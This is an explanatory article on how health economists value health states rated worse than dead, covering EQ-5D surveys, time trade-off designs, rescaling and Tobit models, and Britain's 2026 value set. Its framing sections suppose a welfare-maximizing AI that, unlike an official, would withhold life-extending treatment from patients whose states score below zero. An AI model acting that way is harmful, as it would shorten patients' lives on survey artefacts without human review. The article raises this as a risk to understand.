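# How welfare-optimizing AI should handle health states rated worse than death

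## The health scale and why its zero matters to an optimizer

Health economists measure the benefit of medical care in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine how long people live with how healthy they are. A year in full health scores 1, being dead scores 0, and a year of illness usually scores something in between. In surveys, however, members of the public regularly rate some severe conditions so low that their scores fall below 0. Economists call these conditions states worse than dead. Health services have used such scores for decades, as one input among many. The scores raise a harder problem for an artificial intelligence (AI) system told by its designers to maximize total welfare, because a shorter life in such a state scores higher than a longer one.

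A score below 0 is an average of survey answers about a written description of a health state. Few respondents have lived with illness that severe, and none of them is judging an actual person's life, so the score is no evidence that a given person would be better off dead.

### From a questionnaire to a QALY

A health state is a description of someone's health, such as "unable to walk, in moderate pain, not anxious". Its value is the score for one year spent in it. To find a person's QALYs, an analyst multiplies the years in each state by that state's value and adds the results. Four years at a value of 0.5 come to 2 QALYs, the same as two years at 1. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, include a final term for time spent dead, multiplied by zero, so years after death don't change the total. The benefit of a treatment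 is the difference between the total with it and the total without it.

The descriptions come from standard questionnaires, and most of the evidence on negative scores uses the EQ-5D. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, as Cooper explains in *Better data for better decisions* for NICE, the body that decides which treatments the National Health Service in England should offer. The older version, the EQ-5D-3L, has three levels for each item and so describes 243 states. The newer EQ-5D-5L has five levels and describes 3,125. Researchers write each state as five digits, which in the EQ-5D-5L range from 11111 for no problems to 55555 for the worst level on every item. Someone in state 52331 cannot walk about, has slight trouble washing or dressing, has moderate trouble with usual activities and moderate pain, and is not anxious or depressed.

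A code only describes a health state. To find its value, the analyst looks it up in a value set, a table that gives a country's value for every state the questionnaire can describe. Researchers build these tables from surveys of the general public. For the newest British table, they interviewed 1,200 adults between January and September 2023, nearly all by video call, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics. Each person valued ten states by time trade-off, which finds how many years in full health someone considers as good as a fixed number of years in a worse state. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate values for the whole table, and the lowest are well below zero. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would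 adopt the new table, replacing one based on interviews from the 1990s.

Each QALY figure therefore depends on two groups of people. Patients describe their health in a questionnaire, and the public imagines that health and decides what a year of it is worth. The calculation does not include the patients' own opinion of their lives.

Adding everything up into one total requires further assumptions, which Turner and colleagues list. The value of a state must not depend on how long it lasts. A QALY must count the same whoever gains it. People must also be neutral about risk in length of life, so that one extra year for certain is as good to them as an even chance of two extra years or none. Studies that offer people gambles over survival consistently find that they depart from this last assumption. An analyst can treat the assumptions as approximations and discount the answer accordingly, but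 they matter more for a system that works only from the total.

### How dead came to score zero

*Quantifying life* (MacKillop and Sheard, 2018) traces part of the QALY's origin to operational researchers in the United States and Canada in the late 1960s. Operational research applies mathematics to planning, and the early health indexes were meant to let planners compare the outputs of different health programmes.

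One of the most influential health indexes, introduced by Fanshel and Bush (1970) in *A Health-Status Index and its Application to Health-Services Outcomes*, did not allow negative values. It placed everyone on a continuum from function to dysfunction, according to how far they could carry on their usual daily activities. Each position had a weight based on the value judgements of the administrators in charge of policy. Death was at the bottom, as absolute dysfunction. Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020), in *Drop Dead*, a history and critique of the health scale, point out that nothing could rank lower because a person cannot perform fewer than none of the activities of daily life.

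In 1972, George Torrance and colleagues reinterpreted the weights as measures of preference. Preference has no natural minimum, since somebody may prefer being dead to being in a certain state. They kept 1 for healthy and 0 for dead, a choice they called arbitrary and made for convenience. Their scale also allowed for "negative values assigned to fates 'worse than death', if they exist" (quoted in Sampson and colleagues). They gave no argument for setting zero at dead rather than at, say, the worst possible state of health.

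The modern scale therefore has two odd features. It has a maximum of 1 but no fixed minimum, and a treatment can yield more QALYs than the patient has years to live. For example, a patient who spends one year in a state valued at 0.8 instead of one valued at −0.5 gains 1.3 QALYs.

Later theorists found a reason for the zero, called the zero condition. *Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y*, a study of the children's version of the questionnaire, gives its standard form. Nobody has grounds to prefer zero years in one health state to zero years in another, since neither involves any time. All lives of no further length must therefore be equally good, so being dead has a value of 0. Sampson and colleagues accept that the dead gain no QALYs, but deny that survey respondents therefore have to compare illnesses with being dead. One of the four views below stems from this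 disagreement.

The zero on the health scale is the value of being dead, whereas "death" can mean either that state or the event of dying. Dying happens to a living person over time, and that time has its own value, like any other period of illness. Sampson and colleagues stress that assigning zero to the state does not make the event worth zero. The number excludes what a person fears about dying and what a family loses. "State worse than dead" is therefore a better term than "worse than death", although much of the literature uses the latter.

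### The sign rule

Each additional year a person lives in a health state with value *v* changes the total by *v*, so more years in that state raise the total if *v* is above zero and fewer years raise it if *v* is below zero. The size of *v* affects how an extra year compares with other uses of money or effort, but not whether it counts as a gain or a loss.

A treatment that gives a patient ten more years without changing their health adds 1 QALY if their health state is valued at 0.1, and takes 1 QALY away if it is valued at −0.1. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, gives an example using the negative value. Alice can expect to live ten years in her present state on the standard treatment and twenty on a new one that costs the same. Her total is −1 QALY on the standard treatment and −2 on the new one, so an economic evaluation would reject the new treatment as worse and no cheaper,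 even though Alice might desperately want it and might well enjoy her life.

The position of zero doesn't matter in this way when a treatment improves health without changing length of life. Suppose a second country's table rates every state of illness 0.2 higher than the first country's. A treatment that moves a patient from 0.3 to 0.5 for ten years on the first table moves them from 0.5 to 0.7 on the second. It is worth 2 QALYs on both, because the difference between the two values is the same. But Alice's ten extra years go from a loss of 1 QALY to a gain of 1, because the value of extra years depends on how far her state is above or below zero.

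Britain's change of value set shows the same effect on a modest scale, without any change of sign. The two tables have nearly the same lowest value. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a London research institute, describes an analysis by Biz and colleagues which found that the new table's values are higher on average and closer together. Higher values make an extra year of illness worth more, and smaller gaps between values make an improvement in health worth less. Treatments that prolong life will therefore tend to look better value than they did, and treatments that only improve its quality will tend to look worse, though no patient's condition has changed.

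### What a maximizer does that an official need not

A welfare-optimizing AI predicts how each available action would affect people's welfare, puts a number on each possible outcome and picks the action with the highest expected total. The expected total weights each outcome by its probability, so an even chance of 10 QALYs or none has an expected total of 5, and the system would choose it over a certain 4. Any system that chooses this way is a maximizer, however it measures welfare.

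A narrow welfare optimizer picks treatments for a hospital or an insurer by their expected QALYs, using a short list of actions and values taken directly from a value set. A broad one is a general system told to raise human welfare, with influence over budgets, research or public policy. Its designers may not know about the EQ-5D, but if its measure adds up welfare over time, the measure must fix a level at which a further year of life adds nothing. The question of what lies below that level then arises, as it does for the QALY. Health economics is a good place to study this question because it has tables of values drawn from surveys and a record of what went wrong in making them.

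A program that prints expected QALYs beside each treatment and leaves the decision to a doctor is not a maximizer in this sense, because a person can overrule the calculation. An official who saw Alice's result could recognize that something had gone wrong, set the figure aside and approve the treatment. Officials do depart from such figures. In *The greatest happiness of the greatest number?*, Teerawattananon and Russell (2008) gave 36 people with a major role in Thai health-care decisions the cost and QALY data on two competing treatments, gallbladder surgery and kidney dialysis, and 26 were not convinced. The case was hypothetical and did not depend on negative values, so it is evidence only that people who read such figures feel free to disagree with them. NICE told those it consulted on the new value set that it would offset any bad effects by "promoting existing flexibilities" in its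 methods.

This safeguard is weak because officials can overrule only what they notice. Evaluations normally use the average value for a group of patients. If Alice, at −0.1, shares a diagnosis with two people at 0.2 and 0.4, the average is about 0.17, and officials who see only that figure can't tell that it includes a negative value. Schneider argues that negative values lower the apparent worth of life-extending treatment in this hidden way for many groups of patients.

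A maximizer picks the option with the highest total, even when the result is visibly absurd. No later step checks whether the table was a sensible guide unless a designer has added one. A maximizer may also weigh options that never reach an official. A health agency assesses treatments that companies and clinicians bring to it, which are meant to help patients live longer or better. A system that compares everything within its power also compares giving a treatment with withholding it, for every patient, and where a patient's health state has a negative value, the shorter life has the higher total. The better such a system is at finding the highest total, the more its choices depend on whether the zero is in the right place.

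### Four views

People disagree about whether negative values are a problem and, if so, how to fix it. Some would use the values unchanged, because the public gave those answers and because raising them to zero would understate the value of relieving the worst suffering. Schneider would never let a year of life count for less than zero, whatever the survey average. Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2024), in *Is anchoring at ‘dead’ a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?*, would remove death from the scale, so that surveys compare health states only with one another. A fourth view is that life-and-death choices should be left to the person concerned, and that no system should be allowed to settle them by comparing totals.

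These views differ on three questions. The first is what the survey answers mean. A respondent who rates a described state below being dead may be reporting a real preference about living in it, or may only be saying that it sounds terrible. The second is whether to rely on the judgement of the public, who imagine the state, or of the people who live in it. The third is what a maximizer does with the numbers. There are theorems as well as arguments on this question, and a rule that works well enough for a committee may be unsafe for a maximizer.

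## How surveys put a number on a state worse than dead

In time trade-off, the usual method for the EQ-5D, interviewers offer respondents a series of choices between two imagined lives instead of asking them for a number. An analyst then calculates a value, such as −0.4, from the point at which the respondent finds the two lives equally good. A negative value therefore depends on which lives the interviewer offered, and researchers have changed those lives more than once.

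### States better than dead

The respondent reads a description of a health state and sees two lives shown as bars on a screen. Life A is 10 years in full health, and Life B is 10 years with the problems described. Both end in death. Life A gets shorter each time the respondent prefers it and longer each time they don't, until the two lives seem about equally good. If *x* years in full health are as good as 10 years in the state, the state's value is *x*/10. Someone who settles on 7 years gives the state a value of 0.7.

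The formula follows from how QALYs are calculated. Ten years at value *v* total 10*v* QALYs, *x* years in full health total *x*, and setting the two equal gives *v* = *x*/10. For all the time trade-off formulas below, the analyst likewise assumes that two lives the respondent finds equally good have the same QALY total, and solves for *v*. So the method already relies on the QALY's assumption that a state's value doesn't depend on how long it lasts.

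This task can't produce a negative value, because the smallest possible *x* is 0. If a respondent would choose immediate death over 10 years in the state, the analyst learns only that the value is 0 or lower. A longer bar wouldn't help. Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya (2008) explain why in *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead*, a review of time trade-off (TTO) methods. Life A contains only full health and being dead, and this respondent thinks both are better than the state, so no mixture of the two can be as bad as Life B.

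Of the 369 articles in the review, 333 assumed that every state was better than dead, and only 29 let respondents rate a state as worse than dead. One reason so few did is that most time trade-off studies ask patients about their own health, and it is hard to justify asking ill people whether their own state is worse than being dead. Of the 29, 27 asked only about imagined states.

### Immediate death as the comparison

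In 1982 Torrance described a separate task for states worse than dead. Respondents compare immediate death with a 10-year life spent partly in full health and partly in the state. Torrance put the healthy years first. The Measurement and Valuation of Health study, the 1990s British survey behind the value set that NICE has decided to replace, put the years in the state first, so that respondents had to think about living through them before they reached the healthy years. Of the 29 studies, 23 used the British version and 4 used Torrance's.

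In the British version, the respondent chooses between dying now and living 10 − *x* years in the state followed by *x* years in full health. The interviewer varies *x* until the respondent has no preference. Being dead counts as 0 and a year in full health as 1, so the value *v* of a year in the state satisfies (10 − *x*)*v* + *x* = 0, which gives *v* = −*x*/(10 − *x*). A worse state takes more healthy years to offset, which makes *v* more negative.

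| Years in the state | Years in full health afterwards (*x*) | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 |
| 2 | 8 | −4 |
| 1 | 9 | −9 |
| 0.25 | 9.75 | −39 |

The values fall faster and faster because the time in the state, which the respondent is valuing, shrinks as the healthy time grows. In the ordinary task, changing the answer by a year always changes the value by 0.1. In this one, cutting the time in the state from 8 years to 7 lowers the value by 0.18, while cutting it from 2 years to 1 lowers it by 5 (Devlin, Buckingham and colleagues, 2010, *A comparison of alternative variants of the lead and lag time TTO*).

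The figure of −39 reflects the survey's design more than anybody's opinion. The British study let people trade in steps of three months, so the shortest illness they could choose was three months. With steps of a year the lowest possible value would have been −9, and with steps of a month it would have been −119. Strictly, a respondent who refuses any time at all in the state gives it a value of minus infinity, and one such answer would make the average minus infinity. To deal with the extreme answers, the British researchers rescaled all the negative values so that none fell below −1.

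Even without the extremes, it is doubtful whether an analyst can average the answers to the two tasks. Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2009), in *A uniform Time Trade Off method for states better and worse than dead*, object that the ordinary task fixes the time in the state at 10 years, while the British task varies it. The tasks also differ in what follows the illness, which is death in the ordinary task and full recovery in the British one. People may judge the same illness differently when it is part of a decline than when it is part of an improvement, and some may not believe in the recovery. If the two tasks measure on different scales, averaging wrongly treats −0.3 from one respondent as cancelling 0.3 from another.

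The British values have unusually large gaps around zero, where the survey switches from one task to another. Tilling and colleagues describe an analysis by Stalmeier and colleagues (2005), which found that neighbouring states differed in value at least twice as much just above and just below zero as elsewhere on the scale. Many answers were exactly 0 but few were close to it, so a state that people rated below dead tended to come out far below. People may really feel that way, but the switch of task could also produce the gap. The interviewer first asks outright whether 10 years in the state would be worse than dying now, and someone who has just said yes may go on to exaggerate how bad the state is. A value set averages over respondents, so exaggeration by a minority can pull a state's average below zero even when most people put it above. A welfare-maximizing AI would then treat extra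 years in that state as a loss instead of a gain.

### Lead time

Robinson and Spencer suggested a way round this in 2006. They added some years of full health, called lead time, to the start of both lives, so that a respondent who strongly dislikes the state has more years to give up. Tilling and colleagues looked for alternatives by examining all 21 combinations of three kinds of trade and seven options for added time, including none. Healthy lead time was the only design that could value states both better and worse than dead, kept the time in the state fixed and didn't require anyone to imagine being dead for some years and then alive again.

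In the usual form, Life B is 10 years in full health followed by 10 years in the state, and Life A is *x* years in full health. When the respondent finds the two lives equally good, 10 + 10*v* = *x*, so *v* = (*x* − 10)/10. An answer of 13 years gives 0.3, and 10 years gives 0. An answer of 6 years gives −0.4, because the respondent would give up 4 healthy years to avoid the 10 ill ones. Each extra year in the answer raises *v* by 0.1 everywhere on the scale. The interviewer never has to ask whether the state is worse than dead, so a respondent can give it a negative value without noticing.

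The drawback of adding lead time is that the survey can't record values below a certain limit. If a respondent judges *x* years in full health to be as good as *L* healthy years followed by *T* years in the state, the state's value is (*x* − *L*)/*T*. The lowest possible answer is *x* = 0, which gives a value of −*L*/*T*. With 10 healthy years followed by 10 years in the state, the limit is −1. With 10 healthy years followed by 5 in the state, it is −2, and with 5 followed by 1, it is −5. To record a value of −4 while keeping 10 years in the state, the survey would have to offer 40 healthy years first, which makes little sense to a respondent of 60.

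In 2008, Devlin and colleagues tried the method in home interviews with 109 people in South Yorkshire. The pile of answers at exactly 0 disappeared. But 16 of the 109 used up all of a 15-year lead time on the worst state in the EQ-5D-3L, so they wanted to go below the floor of −1.5. The method assumes, as the ordinary task doesn't, that 10 good years beforehand make no difference to how bad the illness is. It also pushes the illness further into the future, where people who care more about the near term may give it less weight.

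A larger problem was that the amount of lead time offered seemed to influence how much of it people gave up. In the 2010 study, Devlin and colleagues tested several designs on 207 members of the public. The worst state averaged about −0.7 in the two lead-time designs with a floor of −2, and −1.77 in the design with a floor of −5. These averages exclude respondents who gave up all their lead time, around a fifth in each design. The interviewers then offered these people more healthy years, or less time in the state, and 3 to 5% of the sample would not accept the state on any terms.

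A lower floor would reduce the average even if nobody changed their mind, because it allows answers that the higher floor had blocked. A randomized comparison in China gives some evidence that a longer lead time also affects answers the floor doesn't limit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of lead time and visual aids in TTO valuation*, offered people either 5 or 10 healthy years before 5 years of illness, and analysed the answers of 368 of them. The longer lead time lowered the average value across ten states from 0.43 to 0.35. It also reduced the share of answers at zero or above from 86.7% to 81.2%. The lower floor can't explain this second change, because a floor only limits how far below zero an answer can go. Both differences were only just statistically significant. If they are real, the length of the lead time affected whether some people rated a state as better or worse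 than dead.

### The composite task

The EuroQol Group, the research network that owns the EQ-5D, had hoped to use lead time for every state in the new five-level version, but its pilot studies in 2010 and 2011 went badly. *A Program of Methodological Research* (Oppe, Devlin and colleagues, 2014) reports on the main pilot, which had 1,600 respondents in Canada, England, the Netherlands and the United States. Although the screen offered dozens of possible answers, 59% of responses fell on six values, and 19% fell on exactly 0. More than a fifth of responses came after only one or two questions. A large share of respondents traded across all the time on offer, even for states that were plainly not severe.

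The zeros were especially hard to believe because many were for mild states. In the Argentine pilot, 387 people in and around Buenos Aires valued ten states between them. Augustovski, Rey-Ares and colleagues (2013), in *Lead versus lag-time trade-off variants*, found a peak at 0 for every state, including one whose only problem was slight difficulty in walking. Between 60 and 70% of the people who gave a zero reached it in two steps. The software's second question was set at exactly 0, so anyone who wanted to finish could say that the two lives were about the same and move on. Anyone who did this for the walking state rated it as no better than being dead. The rate of inconsistency between the values and the logical order of the states was 41% in one set and 47% in the other.

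It is hard to say how much of this was due to lead time. The Argentine respondents worked at computers in groups, with one interviewer for about ten people, and Augustovski and colleagues think the effects of this setting may have masked all others. In the main pilot in England, each respondent had their own interviewer, and only 8% of answers came after one or two steps, compared with 26% in the other three countries. The earlier trial in South Yorkshire, also face to face, had no peak at zero. An online study of about 5,000 people in the Netherlands produced even more rushed answers than the group sessions did.

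The EuroQol Group went back to individual interviews and combined the two kinds of time trade-off into one composite task. For every state, respondents now start with the ordinary comparison between 10 years in full health and 10 years in the state. Only those who trade away all 10 healthy years move on to lead time. The interviewer announces "a slightly different sort of question", adds 10 healthy years to the start of Life B and restores Life A to 10 years. The state's value is then (*x* − 10)/10, with a floor of −1.

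*Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) tested the method on 121 people in Rotterdam, each of whom valued ten states. Slight difficulty in walking averaged 0.95, compared with 0.44 in the Argentine lead-time group. The most severe state, 53555, averaged −0.10, with clusters of answers at 0 and at −1. Nobody gave a negative value to the mild state or the moderate state that the researchers examined in detail. A typical answer took 68 seconds, compared with 37 in the group sessions and 17 online. Almost everyone found the instructions clear, though 60% had trouble deciding exactly where the two lives became equal.

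The test was favourable because four of the researchers conducted the interviews themselves. The setting also changed along with the task, so we can't tell from the study which of the two improved the answers. The main check was whether mild states scored high and severe ones low, and a method can pass that check while putting zero in the wrong place. The composite task also brings back the change of question at zero that lead time was meant to remove. The change is smaller than in the British study, since the time in the state stays at 10 years and a year's difference is worth 0.1 on both sides of zero. But respondents still see the question change, and they know this happens only for the worst states.

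Interviewers strongly affected the results. After the first national surveys with the composite task, in 2012 and 2013, researchers worried that they had so few negative values. Stolk, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) report in *Overview, Update, and Lessons Learned From the International EQ-5D-5L Valuation Work* that, according to computer records, some interviewers had routinely skipped the explanation of lead time, and their respondents rated no state as worse than dead. About a fifth of respondents had also given some other state a lower value than 55555, the worst health state.

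The EuroQol Group now requires three practice states and monitors interviewers during a survey. Its software flags an interview if, for example, the interviewer left out the lead-time explanation or the respondent finished all ten tasks in under five minutes. An interviewer with four or more flags in the first ten interviews goes back for training, and the survey team may discard the data of anyone who doesn't improve. At the end, respondents see the states they valued in the order their answers imply, with those worse than dead in a darker colour, and can mark any that look wrong. One in three changes their mind about at least one. These measures sharply reduced the clustering and inconsistencies.

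They don't remove the floor, and some respondents still trade away all 20 years. Researchers at the University of Oxford have set out to test changes for these people, such as adding healthy years to the life with the illness instead of taking them from the healthy life.

### Other ways of finding zero

Alternatives to time trade-off have similar difficulties below zero. In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between living in the state for certain and taking a gamble, with probability *p* of full health and probability 1 − *p* of immediate death. The state's value is the *p* at which the two options seem equal, so it can't be negative. For a state worse than dead, the certain option becomes death, and the gamble offers full health with probability *p* and the state otherwise. Setting the gamble's expected value to zero gives the state a value of −*p*/(1 − *p*), which has the same form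 as the older time trade-off formula and likewise has no lower bound. A respondent who needs an 80% chance of full health to accept the gamble gives the state a value of −4, and one who needs 99% gives it −99.

With a rating scale, the respondent marks each state and "dead" on a line from 0, the worst health they can imagine, to 100, the best. To put full health at 1 and dead at 0, the analyst subtracts the rating of dead from the rating of the state and divides by the distance between full health and dead. If full health is at 100, dead at 20 and the state at 5, the value is −15/80, or about −0.19. If dead is at 80 instead, the same state gets −3.75. Most health economists distrust ratings because the respondent gives nothing up. Ratings can also contradict trades. In the South Yorkshire study, almost everyone put dead at the bottom of the scale, but many then traded as though some states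 were worse than dead.

A third approach asks only which of two states is better. These discrete choices are quick and work well online, but on their own they show only how states compare with one another, not how any state compares with being dead. One remedy is to attach a length of time to each state. If people tend to prefer 1 year in a state to 10, its value must be negative. The result then depends heavily on how the analyst models time. In *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020) collected such choices from 299 people in Britain. A model that counted every year equally put the worst EQ-5D-3L state at −0.80. A model that gave later years less weight, at a rate fitted to the data, put it at −0.23 using the same choices.

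The other remedy is to offer "dead" as one of the options. The Spanish pilot asked people to compare each state with being dead as well as with another state. *The Better than Dead Method* (van Hoorn, Donders and colleagues, 2014) describes a method based on comparing a stated length of time in a health state with being dead. Oppe and colleagues note the objection that the model behind the Spanish version treats all respondents as if they had a point at which they would prefer to be dead, when some people would choose any state over being dead.

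Personal utility functions accommodate those people, at least in the interview. In *A new method for valuing health*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018) had interviewers spend about 45 minutes with each of 76 people in the south of England, helping them work out how much each kind of health problem mattered to them. A spreadsheet used each person's answers to rank all 243 states of a three-level questionnaire. The interviewer then looked for where dead belonged in that ranking, first asking the person to choose between 10 years in the worst state and dying now. If the person chose to live, the search ended there. Otherwise, the next choice used the state halfway up the ranking, and each later choice halved the remaining range, so that five answers in all narrowed the position of dead to a range of 15 or 16 states.

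Eighteen of the 76 respondents never chose immediate death, even over the worst state the questionnaire can describe. When the interviewers asked these 18 whether they could think of any health problems bad enough to make them choose it, 14 said they couldn't.

To turn a person's ranking into values, the researchers set the score for dead to 0, kept full health at 1, and rescaled the other scores to match. Suppose someone's scores run from 1 for full health to 0 for the worst state, with dead at 0.25. The worst state then gets −0.25/0.75, or −0.33. The closer dead is to full health, the smaller the divisor and the more negative the result. One respondent's answers implied −31 for the worst state, and the researchers excluded that person. The method also can't measure how far above 0 the worst state would be for people who never chose death. Their views therefore can't raise the average as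 much as they should, so the method's average of −0.667 for that state is probably too low.

Shah and colleagues used a simpler version of this search, a rating scale and a form of time trade-off with the same 299 people. When respondents thought about their own health, 23% put the worst state above dead in the time trade-off, almost the same share did so in the search, and 37% did so on the rating scale. Individual answers were less consistent than the similarity of the first two figures suggests. In a single interview of about 40 minutes, nearly half of the respondents put the state above dead by one method and level with or below dead by another.

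## How negative values are bounded and averaged

A value set gives one number for each health state, so researchers have to combine the answers of people who disagree. The older British task made this hard because positive answers stopped at 1 while negative answers could go down to −39. If 39 respondents valued a state at 1, the same as full health, and one valued it at −39, the average would be 0, the same as being dead.

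In older surveys, researchers shrank negative answers to fit between 0 and −1 before averaging them. In newer surveys, the interview stops at −1, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate how far below −1 some people would have gone. Either method can determine whether a state's average is above or below zero.

### Shrinking the negative answers

The usual formula replaces each negative answer *v* with *v*/(1 − *v*). In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* (2012), Bansback, Tsuchiya and colleagues used it in an online survey, citing "consistency with most previous studies". They also tried a linear formula from work by Shaw. If a survey's lowest possible answer is −39, a linear formula that ends at −1 divides every negative answer by 39. An answer of −4 becomes −4/5, or −0.8, under the usual formula and −4/39, or about −0.10, under the linear one.

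| Raw answer *v* | *v*/(1 − *v*) | *v*/39 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| −1 | −0.50 | −0.03 |
| −4 | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| −9 | −0.90 | −0.23 |
| −39 | −0.975 | −1 |

The usual formula moves most of the strongly negative answers close to −1, while the linear one moves most of them close to 0. Suppose half the respondents value a state at 0.3 and the other half give it a raw −1. Under the usual formula, the −1 becomes −0.5 and the average is −0.1, so the state is rated worse than death. Under the linear formula, the −1 becomes −0.03 and the average is about 0.14, so the state is rated better than death.

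Neither formula follows from what respondents said. Someone with a raw value of −4 told the interviewer that 2 years in the state followed by 8 years in full health would be no better than dying now. With a value of −4, that life adds up to 0 QALYs, as it should, but with −0.8 it adds up to 6.4 QALYs, and with −0.10 to about 7.8. An analyst who uses −0.8 or −0.10 therefore credits a large benefit to a life that this person considered no better than dying now.

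The usual formula converts a raw value of −*x*/(10 − *x*), where *x* is the number of healthy years, to −*x*/10. This resembles the *x*/10 of the ordinary task only algebraically, because *x* measures something different in each task. The divisor of 39 depends on the survey's three-month steps. With one-month steps, a raw value of −4 would become −0.03 instead of −0.10.

Analysts had good reason to distrust the raw answers, because the task magnifies them as the time in the state shrinks. But analysts can't tell from this which smaller number the respondent would have meant.

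Analysts can also change an average by deciding whose answers to keep. Each of the Canadian respondents valued five states, a mixture of mild and severe. Bansback and colleagues treated rating four or five of them as worse than dead as a sign that someone wasn't engaging with the task. Of the 2,033 people who finished, 527 did so. The researchers excluded them and others, such as people who gave worse states higher values, for a total of 888 people, or 44%. Many had probably misunderstood the task, but the researchers also excluded anyone who sincerely considered most of the states worse than dead, so the averages are probably higher.

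### Answers at the floor

The lowest possible answer in the composite task is −1. Some people who give it may value the state at −1, while others would have gone lower if the interviewer had offered them more years to give up. An analyst can take the −1 at face value or treat it as censored, meaning that the true value is known only to be −1 or lower.

Analysts who treat an answer of −1 as censored, meaning that the respondent's true value may be lower, usually fit a Tobit model. They assume that respondents' true values for each state follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which can extend below −1. They then use the answers above −1 and the share of answers at −1 to estimate the curves that best fit the data for all the surveyed states together. The centre of each curve becomes the state's value.

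Suppose the curve for a severe state has its centre at −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. About 31% of the curve then lies below −1, and that part averages about −1.5. If the analyst counted each answer in that part as −1, the state's average would be about −0.44. The model's average of −0.6 is lower because it assigns the people at the −1 floor an average of −1.5, a value they had no way to report. That value comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

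In *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, Manski and Mullahy (2026) object to using Tobit models for value sets. Manski served on the steering group of the latest British survey, and Mullahy on its quality-control team. They point out that Tobit estimates are unreliable when the true values don't follow a bell curve with the same spread for every state. They also doubt that people have well-defined values for very severe states, which are hard to imagine. Finally, they object to versions that treat answers of 1 as censored, because this implies hidden values above full health, which is by definition the top of the scale.

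The British answers, which Manski and Mullahy reanalysed, give a reason to doubt that such answers follow a bell curve. The mean and median of a bell curve are the same. A floor at −1 can only raise the recorded mean, because it replaces lower answers with −1, and it doesn't change the median unless at least half the answers are at the floor. If the answers followed a bell curve, the recorded mean would therefore be at or above the median, but for most of the severe states it is well below. State 51451, for example, has a mean of 0.02 and a median of about 0.3. A minority of very low answers seems to be pulling the mean down further than it would in a bell curve.

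Researchers can learn about the hidden answers more directly by lowering the floor and asking again. When Devlin and colleagues compared lead times, the average for the worst state was much lower with the longer lead time, which set a lower floor, but the longer lead time may itself have led people to give lower answers. A few of their respondents would not accept the state on any terms. Fitting a bell curve assigns these respondents a finite value, although no finite number represents their answer.

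The 1,056 usable British answers for 55555, the worst state in the EQ-5D-5L, average −0.48, while the state's value in the final British table is −0.567. The model's smoothing of estimates across states may explain part of the gap, but the treatment of answers at the floor also lowers the value.

### What the national tables show

Countries and surveys differ a great deal in how low their values go.

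| Survey | Questionnaire | Treatment of negative answers | Value of the worst state |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1990s | EQ-5D-3L | Rescaled to stay above −1 | −0.594 |
| Canada, 2012 | EQ-5D-3L | Rescaled by *v*/(1 − *v*) | −0.309 (average answer) |
| England, 2018 | EQ-5D-5L | Floor of −1, combined with discrete choices | −0.285 |
| UK, 2026 | EQ-5D-5L | Floor of −1, Tobit model | −0.567 |

The share of states below zero varies even more. It is over a third in the older British table but 5.1% in the 2018 English table (Devlin and colleagues, *Valuing health-related quality of life*). One reason for the high British share is that the statistical model behind that table takes an extra 0.269 off any state with an extreme problem on at least one item, on top of the reduction for the problem itself (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026, *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*). This extra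 reduction applies to 211 of the 243 states.

The conduct of the interviews is a likelier explanation for much of the difference than the public becoming much less pessimistic about illness by 2018 and then changing its mind again. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) collects the criticisms that independent reviewers made of the English survey. Respondents found the tasks difficult, their answers bunched at easy values such as 0, 0.5 and 1, and some gave worse states higher values than better ones. The 48 interviewers often departed from the protocol. Respondents also made little use of the task for states worse than dead. The early composite surveys showed that people may give no negative values at all if interviewers skip the explanation of lead time, so the 5.1% figure could well be too low.

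Reviewers also criticized the sample, which didn't match the population in age, sex or education. They criticized the model for mixing time trade-off answers with discrete choices and for treating answers of 1 as censored. Devlin and colleagues defended their work and rejected some of these points. NICE still declined to use the table, citing an independent quality review and reports from four experts. It told companies with five-level data to convert their results to the older three-level values.

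Rowen and colleagues designed the next survey to address these complaints. They planned to use about 13 interviewers, each doing around 100 interviews, and to show every respondent both forms of the task during the practice round. They dropped the discrete choices and specified a Tobit model with censoring only at −1. They also left out any answer respondents marked for reconsideration at the end of the interview. Manski and Mullahy applied the same exclusions, which removed 1,320 of the 12,000 answers.

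The resulting table has a worst value of −0.567, close to the −0.594 of the 1990s. This agreement is weak evidence that the public values the worst health state at about −0.6, because the two numbers come from different questionnaires, tasks and ways of handling extreme answers. The British researchers of the 1990s shrank raw answers that could reach −39, while their successors extended downwards a set of answers that stopped at −1.

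NICE justified the new table by the age of the old one and the quality of the new survey. Attitudes, medical care and the make-up of the population have changed since the early 1990s, and a quality-control team from outside the study checked the data and modelling. Lamb reports that NICE adopted the table in August 2026 for its appraisals of medicines and its guidelines. In its consultation, NICE had proposed applying the new values only to evaluations that began after it published the updated manuals.

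### What the new British table changes

The two British tables differ greatly above their lowest values. The average value across all the states each questionnaire can describe is 0.137 in the old table and 0.322 in the new one. These averages count every state equally, regardless of how many patients are in it, but they show that a table's lowest value is a poor guide to the rest of its values.

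To see how the change would affect real decisions, Biz and colleagues reran the economic models behind 39 NICE decisions published between 2016 and 2024. They converted the old values into new ones using data from 50,000 people who had filled in both versions of the questionnaire, and changed nothing else in the models.

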